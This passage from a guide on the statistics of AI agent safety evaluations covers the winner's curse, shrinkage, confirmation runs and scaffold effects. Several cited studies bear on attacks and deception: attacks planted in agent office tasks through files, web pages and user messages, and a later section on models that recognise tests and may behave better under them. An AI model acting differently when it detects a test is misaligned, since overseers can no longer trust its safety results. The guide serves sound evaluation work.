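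The multiplier, 1.77 here, grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56 for two to 1.03 for four and 2.07 for 32. Splitting a fixed budget among more configurations also makes each observed rate noisier. With 3,200 runs in total, the lowest observed rate would be about 7% among four equally risky configurations and about 3% among 32.

The optimizer's curse is milder when the candidates really differ, because a much worse configuration is unlikely to win by luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original simulated figures but kept the conclusion that expected disappointment falls as the true values move apart.

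The company's rule, which picks the configuration that completes the most tasks among those below 4%, is biased too. A configuration with a true rate of exactly 4% would stay below the limit in about half of 165-run trials, and in those trials its measured rate would average 2.8%. The winning configuration's completion rate is also overestimated, because of the ordinary winner's curse. If all four finalists had a true completion rate of 72%, the highest measured rate among them would be nearly 76% on average.

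The lowest point of a fitted curve is also a selected result, so the predicted minimum of 6.9% in the escalation experiment is probably a little low. The bias should be smaller, because a curve with three coefficients smooths out much of the noise at individual levels.

### Shrinking the lead

Now let the true rates of the 16 configurations vary around 8% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured rates then vary for two reasons, real differences and noise, and their standard deviation is √(1² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.1 points. The best configuration should appear about 1.77 × 2.1 ≈ 3.8 points safer than the average. *Shrinkage* estimates how much of that lead is real:

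corrected rate = average + s²/(s² + e²) × (measured rate − average).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rates and e is the standard error of each measured rate. The fraction is 1/(1 + 1.9²) ≈ 0.22, so the 3.8-point lead shrinks to about 0.8 points. A configuration with a measured rate of 4.2% probably has a true rate near 7.2%. The safest of the 16 would have a true rate of about 6.2% on average, so the company gets less than half of the available improvement. The correction can make the company's reported rate more accurate, but only more runs would have helped it choose a safer configuration.

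This is the same partial pooling as in the pilot. If s and e are right, the corrected rate needs no further adjustment for selection, because it is the best estimate for each configuration given all the measurements.

The formula changes when all configurations attempt the same tasks. An easy set of tasks makes every configuration look safer, which doesn't affect which one wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate this shared error from the error that belongs to each candidate alone. Only the candidate's own error goes into the fraction:

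corrected lead = s²/(s² + e²_own) × measured lead over the average.

If each configuration runs once on each of the same 200 tasks, its own error is about 1.4 points, based on the pilot's variances. The fraction rises to 0.35, and the expected lead falls to 3.0 points, of which about 1.0 is real. Sharing tasks therefore improves the choice and reduces the winner's curse. However, the average of all 16 rates still contains the shared error, also about 1.4 points, and shrinking towards that average does not remove it. This matters when the company compares the result with a fixed limit such as 4%.

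The company also has to estimate s, and 16 measured rates allow only an imprecise estimate. In the example with separate tasks, subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured rates gives s² = 1.0 with a standard error of about 1.7, so the configurations may all be equally risky. The overall average may also be the wrong value to shrink towards. If the factorial has shown that the checking model lowers the rate, the company should shrink each configuration's measured rate towards the rate that the main effects predict for it.

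### What happens when a small test set picks the winner

Hu and Tang measured the curse in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model proposed four new versions of the instructions. The system scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version, a rule known as *greedy acceptance*. It reused the same items for 20 rounds. They also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

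In a preregistered study, small Qwen models sorted questions by type, sorted messages from bank customers and solved school mathematics problems. With 16 selection items, the system's own final score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task, and with 256 items the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages with 16 items, the system's own score rose by 12.5 points while its held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points (standard error 0.7).

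Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. Hu and Tang tried McNemar's test, a Bayesian rule based on a pilot, and select-then-confirm, which chooses a change on half the items and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half. With 16 items, held-out gain was 2.1 points lower under the Bayesian rule than under greedy acceptance and 1.6 points lower under select-then-confirm, but neither difference was significant. McNemar's test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question-sorting task because it rejected nearly every change. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted two changes, compared with 22 under the greedy rule.

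Final scores from select-then-confirm still exceeded held-out accuracy by 10 to 18 points, even though the method is meant to catch instructions that score well by chance. The confirming half of the data was independent of the choice of instructions only in the first round. In later rounds, the current instructions already depended on both halves.

The curse persisted with a newer model and a better starting point. When Qwen3.5-4B began from competent instructions, the reported gains in runs with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. When GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, started from its own best program, the reported gain was 25 points on each of the same tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

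These figures come from 20 or more rounds of selection, so they are too large for a sweep that chooses once. The changes accepted in the first round are a closer match. Their measured gains exceeded the real gains by 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The selection model behind the shrinkage formula predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. Its predictions agreed well on average but were off by several points in individual settings.

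### Prompt searches and leaderboards

The more settings an evaluator tries, the more the best one's score overstates its performance. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated two equally good systems whose developers each report their best prompt's score on the same data they used to choose it. The first system came out ahead 48% of the time when both developers tried three prompts, and 94% of the time when its developer tried 50 instead. In the same way, a vendor who sweeps 50 safety configurations could beat an equally careful rival who sweeps three, so a claim about a best configuration should state how many the evaluator tried.

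Zhang and colleagues propose a reporting method called SIREN for use after such a search. It freezes a shortlist of prompts, then randomly splits a separate pool of test items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to give each prompt a weight and the other to score the weighted mixture, and it averages the ten scores. In tests of 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, the winning prompt's score on the data used to select it was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value, while SIREN's score stayed within 0.2 points of it.

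Much of that gap arises because the two methods estimate different things. SIREN's weights rise so gently with the score that a prompt with 40% correct answers gets only 1.22 times the weight of one with 20%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which a good prompt should beat. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the plain winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. A company that will deploy one configuration needs that configuration's rate, so it should use splits that each pick a single winner.

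Public leaderboards have far more test items than Hu and Tang's loops, and the correction is smaller. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. Their method repeatedly draws a smaller sample of tasks, ranks the models again, and measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales that excess down to estimate what it would be with the full number of tasks. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two above 3 points were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

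SWE-bench Verified had 500 tasks and 173 entries. Two systems shared first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered their score to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

Correcting the scores doesn't settle which system is best. The top two systems ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third ranked first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues identify a leading group of 13 systems that the benchmark can't reliably rank, and the group grows to 24 under a stricter standard. A company with nearly tied configurations can choose among them on other grounds, such as cost or the number of approval requests, but it should not claim to have found the safest one.

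### From task scores to unsafe actions

None of these studies measured unsafe actions. Their arithmetic still applies, because an unsafe-action rate is also an average of noisy yes-or-no results, but the sizes of the effects they found do not apply to unsafe actions.

The winner's curse is usually smaller in percentage points for rare failures. With 500 runs, the standard error is 1.8 points for a rate of 79% and 0.6 points for a rate of 2%, but the second error is much larger relative to its rate. Overstating a 79% success rate by 1 point hardly matters, but an error of the same size can make a configuration with a 2% unsafe-action rate look twice as safe as it is.

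Rare failures also produce misleading zeros. If 16 configurations all have a true unsafe-action rate of 1% and the company runs each 200 times, there is a 90% chance that at least one shows no unsafe actions. The company would probably say that configuration has a clean record.

Agents should make the problem worse in one respect. Hu and Tang's models gave short answers at temperature 0, whereas an agent's run can go differently each time, and Hu and Tang expect this extra noise to enlarge the curse. But safety settings may differ more in their true effects than rewritten prompts do. If a checking model halves the unsafe-action rate, most of its lead is real. The size of the bias depends on s and e for each sweep, so the company can't take it from a study of prompts.

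The shrinkage formula also assumes that errors are random, so it can't correct for the bias introduced when engineers rewrite the safety instructions to prevent unsafe actions they saw in the logs.

### Why running the winner again is not enough

One check is to run the winning configuration again on the same tasks. The new runs have their own random variation, so the new score doesn't depend on luck in the first runs, but it may still be too high if the chosen tasks happened to suit that configuration.

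If each of the 16 equally risky configurations had its own 200 tasks, part of the winner's lucky 3.4 points would come from an unusually mild set of tasks. That part should be about 37%, because differences between tasks made up 37% of the variance of a single run in the pilot (the intraclass correlation). Running the winner on the same tasks again would give about 6.7% on average, while new tasks would give 8%. The 6.7% is worse than the winner's first result, so it looks like a proper correction, but it is still too low.

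When all configurations run on the same tasks, less of the winner's own luck comes from the tasks, because they favour it only to the extent that they suit it better than its rivals. By a rough estimate from the pilot, this accounted for only 7% of the variance of a configuration's own error with one run per task, but the share rises to more than half with 16 runs per task. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't remove this error, or the error from the tasks being mild overall.

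### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks for one frozen winner | new tasks and several hundred runs | works once for each set of tasks |
| Repeated splits of the existing tasks | none | describes the way of choosing more than the final choice |
| Shrinkage | none | depends on an estimate of the true spread |
| Conditional inference on the winner | none | very wide intervals when the race is close |
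| Limited reuse of a held-out set | more held-out tasks | engineers can't study the failures |

To use repeated splits, the company would choose a winner on a random half of its tasks, measure that winner's rate on the other half, and average the difference between its two rates over many random splits. It would then divide this average by √2, because choosing a winner on half the tasks is noisier than choosing on all of them. Xu and colleagues tested this method on simulated leaderboards where they knew the true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high without a correction, 0.06 after repeated splits, 0.21 after their own method and 1.10 after a standard form of shrinkage. Their own method still had the smallest typical error on a single leaderboard (1.55 points, against 1.64 for splits and 1.75 for shrinkage), because the correction from splits varied more.

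Shrinkage probably did badly there because it pulled every score towards the average of all 173 systems. Many of those systems are weak, which makes the true spread look large, so the formula barely adjusts the leaders' scores even though the leaders are close together. The same could happen to a company that includes obviously unsafe configurations when it estimates s.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) instead uses conditional inference, which works from the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. Suppose the best of the 16 configurations shows 4.6%, the runner-up shows 5.5%, and both have independent errors of 1.9 points. Given that the winner had to score below 5.5%, the simplest version of this calculation puts its true rate at about 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to roughly 19%. An ordinary interval would run from 0.9% to 8.3%. The wider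 interval correctly reflects how little a narrow win reveals, but it is useless for testing a 4% limit. Xu and colleagues add that each selection rule needs its own derivation, so the company's rule, which combines a limit, a ranking by completed tasks and a tie-break on approvals, would need one too.

The last remedy is for teams that use the same held-out set repeatedly. Dwork and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* that analysts can safely query such a set many times if a program controls access to it and returns only limited, slightly noisy answers. For a company with rare failures, the added noise could hide the differences it cares about. A simpler version is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With 600 held-out runs, a 4% limit and a permitted error of 0.05, a single attempt passes with up to 15 unsafe runs. If the error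 is split equally between two attempts, each passes with up to 14, and the chance of approving a configuration with a true unsafe rate of 2% on the first attempt falls from 85% to 77%. The engineers may be told that the first attempt failed, but not which tasks it failed on.

Certified sets, described earlier, support the claim that a configuration is below the limit, but they don't make its measured rate unbiased. A company that uses a certified set still needs to correct the measured rate before quoting it.

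Hu and Tang compared three ways to report a system's gain after 19 rounds with 16 selection items.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own score | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 64 new items | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |

Shrinkage removed most of the bias on average, but in individual settings the bias still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The 64 new items removed it in every setting, using about a tenth of the resources the search did. But the typical error was still 5.7 points, almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2, so measuring a small difference still takes many new items.

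### A confirmation run for the winner and the baseline

The company has 800 runs left for its final check against the 4% limit on new tasks. Its plan doesn't require baseline runs, but some are worth including because even the baseline might pass if the new tasks happened to be mild or the model had improved since the sweep. In that case, the company would learn little about the safety settings from the result.

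Suppose that before it starts, the company registers a plan to run the winner once on each of 600 new tasks and the baseline once on each of a random 200 of those tasks. All 800 runs happen in random order, and the model version, the judge and the settings stay fixed. A configuration with a true rate of 2% has an 85% chance of passing with 600 runs, compared with 94% with 800.

The company should not plan this check around the winner's rate in the sweep. If the winner had 2 unsafe runs in 165, its observed rate would be 1.2%. It would almost certainly pass the check if its true rate were also 1.2%, but only 28% of the time if its true rate were 3%. At 3%, the check would need about 2,200 runs to give it an 80% chance of passing.

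| Unsafe runs of the winner in 600 (invented) | Rate | One-sided 95% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | upper limit 2.8% | success |
| 19 | 3.2% | upper limit 4.6% | inconclusive |
| 36 | 6.0% | lower limit 4.5% | failure |

Any count up to 15 is a success, 16 to 32 is inconclusive, and 33 or more shows that the rate is above 4%. In each case, suppose the baseline has 17 unsafe runs in 200, or 8.5%. This is close to its earlier rate and gives no sign that the new tasks are unusual.

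After a success, the company could write:

> We chose this configuration from 32 and then ran it once on each of 600 new tasks. Ten runs (1.7%) contained an unsafe action. The 95% upper limit is 2.8%, below the 4% limit that we registered in advance. The baseline acted unsafely in 17 of 200 runs (8.5%) on a random subset of these tasks.

The difference of 6.8 points has a 95% interval from 2.8 to 10.8, so the company can also say that the configuration is safer than the baseline. It should quote 1.7% as the rate and mention the sweep's 1.2% only as the result that led it to choose this configuration.

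After a failure:

> The configuration acted unsafely in 36 of 600 runs (6.0%) on new tasks. The 95% lower confidence bound is 4.5%, which is above our 4% limit, so we will not deploy it. The observed rate was lower than the baseline's 8.5%, but these runs do not establish that the configuration is safer.

After an inconclusive result:

> The configuration acted unsafely in 19 of 600 runs (3.2%) on new tasks. The 95% upper limit is 4.6%, so we have not shown whether its rate is above or below 4%. Under our plan, we will not deploy it on this evidence.

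If the result is inconclusive, adding the winner's runs from the sweep would raise the risk of a wrong approval, because the company chose this configuration for its good results in those 165 runs. The combined total would be 21 unsafe runs in 765, with an upper limit of 3.9%, and the configuration would pass. Adding another few hundred runs and testing again would also raise that risk, unless the company had planned for it with one of the sequential methods described earlier. It can instead start a new confirmation on unused tasks, choose the number of runs based on a true rate near 3%, and mention the first attempt in the report.

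## Whether the chosen setting holds for other models, scaffolds, tasks and scoring

A successful confirmation means the invented company's result is unlikely to be luck. But every run in the sweep and the confirmation used the same model version, scaffold, kind of task and judge. The configuration that is best of the 32 under those conditions can still do badly when one condition changes, and more runs under the same conditions can't show whether it will.

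### One scaffold, opposite effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. The study scored 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals and *sycophancy* (agreeing with whatever opinion the user states). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. *ReAct* lets the model reason and call simple tools before it answers. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. *Map-reduce* splits a question into sub-questions, handles each in a separate model call, and combines the replies.

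On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce was 7.3 points below direct answers (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, but the difference is still 5.6 points without that model.

The average says little about any one model. Five models answered the same 500 sycophancy questions, with these results.

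| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The changes for Opus and Llama 4 are each more than five standard errors from zero, so noise can't explain them. A company that chose map-reduce after testing it on Llama 4, and then used it with Opus, would have made Opus considerably more sycophantic.

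### Equivalent on average

Gringras set an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance. The 90% intervals for the difference from direct answers lie inside that margin for both ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3) and multi-agent (−1.4 to −0.3), so both scaffolds count as equivalent to direct answers. Both differences are also statistically significant, which is consistent with equivalence because a difference can be real and still too small to matter.

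The result for the multi-agent scaffold is less reassuring when split by benchmark. The scaffold lowered the bias score by 7.6 points, raised truthfulness by 4.1 and sycophancy resistance by 2.1, and hardly changed refusals. These effects cancel out only in this mix of questions. If bias questions had made up half of the mix and the other benchmarks a sixth each, the average change would have been −2.8 points, outside the margin. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test separately.

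Instructions can also have opposite effects on different tasks. Gringras compared chains of calls that differed only in their review instructions. Telling the models to look hard for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark by 2 to 22 points in all six models. This was partly because they more often answered "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Telling them to look hard for misconceptions raised the truthfulness score in all six. The company's safety instructions could also help with one kind of task and hurt with another.

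### The answer format and the scoring rule

Gringras also gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. With the open-ended versions, the models scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on general knowledge. GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy with multiple-choice questions (57.1% against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus did best with open-ended ones (75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the others, so some of each gap may come from the scoring.

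The format also explains part of the damage from map-reduce, because the calls that handled the sub-questions rarely included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. An agent that delegates work to other agents could lose a safety instruction in the same way, so the company should check in the logs whether its instructions reach every call.

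An earlier analysis had detected refusals with keywords instead of a judge model, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Under keyword scoring, DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests got worse by 14.2 points, while the judge showed an improvement of 3.6. Keyword scoring also put the share of sub-calls that leaked information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% for the judge. Changing the scoring rule can therefore reverse a conclusion, a problem that goes beyond the judge variance measured in the pilot.

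The results changed between versions of the study too. In a post on the first version, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a format gap of 16.2 points on the bias benchmark, more than three times the current figure. The October version also drops 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Specification curves

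A *specification curve* shows whether a conclusion depends on the choices made in the analysis. The evaluator lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination, and plots the estimates in order of size. Gringras varied which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three) and how to treat answers that the program couldn't parse (two), which makes 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, with *odds ratios* from 0.51 to 0.73, where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of a safe answer. The multi-agent results were significant in 15 of the 18 analyses and the ReAct results in 12, so whether their small effects count as significant depends partly on the analysis.

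Eighteen analyses that agree are weaker evidence than 18 independent confirmations, because they use mostly the same data. They also cover only the choices that the evaluator chose to vary. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance, and the main curve varies three of them. A larger exploratory curve varies nine.

A specification curve may also miss a bug. In a side experiment, one program read the pronoun "I" as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, and fixing it reduced the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15.

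The company could analyse the results of its confirmation under every combination of three choices: which of three judges to use, whether to count crashed runs as safe or unsafe, and whether to include runs that hit a limit. These 12 analyses need no new agent runs. The company should still base its deployment decision on the analysis in the registered plan, but it should report if several of the others put the upper limit above 4%.

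### The reliability of a single safety score

Could an evaluator average all the benchmarks and scaffolds into one safety score for each model? The *generalizability coefficient*, G, measures whether differences in such a score would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance).

The error variance measures how much the models' relative scores change with the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. A G of 1 means that the models would keep the same relative scores on any similar set of benchmarks and scaffolds, and a G of 0 means that the differences between their scores come entirely from which set was used.

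Gringras estimates G at 0.251. The variance between models is 0.00069, which implies an error variance of about 0.0021. The models' lasting differences have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of tests shifts their scores by about 4.5 points. The calculation uses only five models, so the 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. The score might be useless or quite reliable, which makes it a poor basis for a deployment decision. Gringras projects that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise G to only 0.51.

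Scaffold type explains 0.5% of the variation in the outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. This gap doesn't show that the scaffold is unimportant, because its effects partly cancel across models and benchmarks. The benchmarks' averages were also bound to differ, since the benchmarks define safety differently and vary in difficulty.

### Twenty pairings of scaffold and model

Gringras studied answers to questions, whereas Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, tested agents that work with files, web pages and tools. They planted attacks in 76 office tasks to make 328 cases. They ran each case once with every pairing of four scaffolds and five models, for 6,560 runs. Of these runs, 68% were unsafe, and 97% of those still completed the task. In some cases a blocked attempt still counted as unsafe, so these rates aren't comparable with the company's.

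| Unsafe runs | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen3.7-Plus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 65% | 79% | 90% | 60% | 51% | 69% |
| OpenClaw | 66% | 83% | 77% | 58% | 46% | 66% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 79% | 77% | 62% | 46% | 66% |
| Codex | 66% | 81% | 90% | 66% | 51% | 71% |

On average, the model affects the rate much more than the scaffold does. But changing the scaffold moves DeepSeek's rate by 13 points and GPT-5.5's by only 2. If the runs were independent, scaffold effects this uneven across models would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. Most of the evidence for this unevenness comes from DeepSeek. A company that tested scaffolds only with GPT-5.5 would conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly matters.

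The runs aren't fully independent because several cases share a task, so Zhou and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole source tasks. The rate they used for this leaves out inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have encountered the attack. Qwen3.7-Plus was unsafe in 60% of the remaining runs (54% to 67%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91% (88% to 93%). The scaffolds ranged from 73% to 79%, with overlapping intervals.

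Zhou and colleagues also matched cases that shared a task, a tactic and an intended harm but delivered the attack by different routes, such as a file or a web page. The unsafe rate differed between routes by 41 points on average, but each comparison has only one run per route, so chance could explain a difference this large. Two runs that each have a 68% chance of being unsafe would disagree 44% of the time even if the route had no effect. Better evidence comes from nine matched sets, in which attacks in the user's message succeeded 81% of the time and attacks on web pages 59%.

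A scaffold's effect can also disappear when the model version changes. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without five scaffolds for scientific work. They counted a request as successful if at least one of three attempts produced harmful help. One scaffold, DrugAgent, raised the success rate by 70 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0 for GPT-6-Luna.

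### Choosing for the worst case

The company can choose its safety settings, but it can't control which model version the developer will offer next year or how clearly employees will write their requests. In *robust parameter design*, a method from manufacturing, the evaluator varies such conditions, called *noise factors*, during the experiment. The evaluator tests each configuration under every combination of noise factors, then chooses one that works acceptably in all of them.

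| Stricter settings (invented) | Current model, clear requests | Current model, vague requests | New model, clear requests | New model, vague requests | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D: safety instructions, checking model | 1% | 2% | 1% | 8% | **3.0%** | 8% |
| B and D: network limits, checking model | 3% | 3.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.25% | **3.5%** |
| A: escalation threshold | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |

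The configuration with safety instructions has the lowest average rate, but it reaches 8% when the new model receives vague requests. The rate with network limits never exceeds 3.5%, so that configuration is the better choice for a company that accepts at most 4%. Choosing for low variation alone would be a mistake, because the third configuration's rate is constant but above 4%.

This kind of choice is possible only when settings interact with conditions. If the new model raised every configuration's rate by the same amount, the same configuration would be best everywhere. In the table, the effect of safety instructions depends on how the model interprets them, while network limits work the same way whatever the model does.

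Whether to use the average or the worst case depends on the condition. The company receives a mix of clear and vague requests, so it should average over them, using their real shares. A new model version affects every run at once, so the company should take the worst case over versions. If half of all requests are vague, the configuration with safety instructions would have a rate of 1.5% before the update and 4.5% after it. If some employees send only vague requests, the company also needs a separate limit for those requests.

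Measuring a configuration's worst case takes many runs. If its true rate were 3.25% in all four conditions, the highest of four rates measured from 100 runs each would average about 5%. This upward bias, the winner's curse in reverse, would make a good configuration appear to fail. Certifying the four conditions separately, with 600 runs each, takes 2,400 runs per configuration, and a configuration with a true rate of 2% throughout would pass all four tests only about 52% of the time. The company should test only a few finalists this way, not all 32 configurations, and only in the conditions most likely to matter.

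Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends testing agents with reworded prompts, different data formats and simulated faults such as failed connections, and reporting the worst outcomes along with the averages. In the university's tests of 14 models, agents often coped well with real technical faults but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. Future model versions don't exist yet, so the company can use an older version and a model from another developer as stand-ins. Testing these can show which configurations depend heavily on one model, but it can't predict the next version's rate.

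### Agents that recognise a test

A sweep can also mislead if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same developer's older models.

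Li and colleagues measured models' ability to recognise tests, but a model with that ability may not use it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Kaplan cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. But in Kaplan's own study of models with harmful fine-tuning, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change in behaviour as the others.

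The company can calculate how often the agent could recognise a test without overturning the result. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the test runs and never acts unsafely in them. Its rate of unsafe actions in real use is then the measured rate divided by 1 − r. The successful confirmation had an upper limit of 2.8%, which would rise above 4% if r were more than 30%. Using real past requests as tasks makes recognition less likely, but the agent could still recognise a test if the stand-in reviewer always replies in the same words. Recognition could also distort the comparison between configurations, for example if safety instructions make an ordinary task look like a test.

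Attackers can also study the chosen configuration and adapt to it, so they may succeed more often than the rate measured on fixed tasks.

### When to test again

Lee and colleagues recommend new safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the control software changes. A full sweep each time would be wasteful, so the company can adjust the amount of testing to suit the change.

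| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New judge or scoring rule | Score the stored logs again |
| New model version, reasoning level, scaffold, tool, checking model or system prompt | Repeat the final check on unused tasks, with the baseline included |
| New kind of task or user | Run the final check on tasks of the new kind |
| Failed or inconclusive check, or a serious incident | Run a new sweep |
| New safety setting | Sweep it together with the settings it may overlap with |

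At the earlier hypothetical price, a final check of 800 runs costs $3,840. Passing it shows that the configuration is still safe enough, but not that it is still the best. After a large change of model, a new sweep may be worthwhile even if the configuration passes, because a safer model might allow looser settings that let it complete more tasks.

The reasoning level is easy to overlook because it looks like a way to control cost. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. Without reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it down to save money may therefore have missed a problem.

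Some changes are unannounced. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To catch such changes, the company can run a fixed set of tasks every week with the chosen configuration. If the unsafe-action rate rises both on these tasks and in real use, the model or the scaffold has probably changed. If it rises only in real use, the requests or the users may have changed.

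Monitoring the agent in use covers real requests, tired reviewers and kinds of harm missing from the test tasks. But unsafe actions are rare, so a rise in their rate takes many runs to detect. Suppose the checking model blocks something in 5% of runs and unsafe actions occur in 1.7%. If both rates rise by 40%, to 7% and 2.38%, detecting the rise with 80% power takes about 2,200 runs in each period, before and after the rise, for blocks and about 6,800 for unsafe actions. Blocks are therefore a useful early signal, although they also become more frequent if the checking model gets stricter. The company should also have people read a random sample of logs, including those that raised no alarm, because automatic alarms can miss failures. If it tests for a change every week, it needs one of the sequential methods described earlier to limit false alarms.
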